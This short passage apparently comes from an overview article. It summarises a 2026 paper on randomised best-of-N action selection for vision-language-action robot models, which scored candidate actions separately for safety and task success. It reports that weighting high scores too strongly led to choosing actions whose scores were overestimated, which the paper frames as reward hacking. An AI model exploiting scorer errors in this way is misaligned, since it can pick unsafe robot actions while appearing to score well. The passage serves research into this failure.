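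Another approach is to pick an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions for each decision and separate scores for safety and task success. Favoring high scores too strongly led to choosing actions whose scores were overestimated, while favoring them too weakly left useful information unused. No single setting was best for both safety and success under every kind of scoring error, and the paper describes the improvement as modest.
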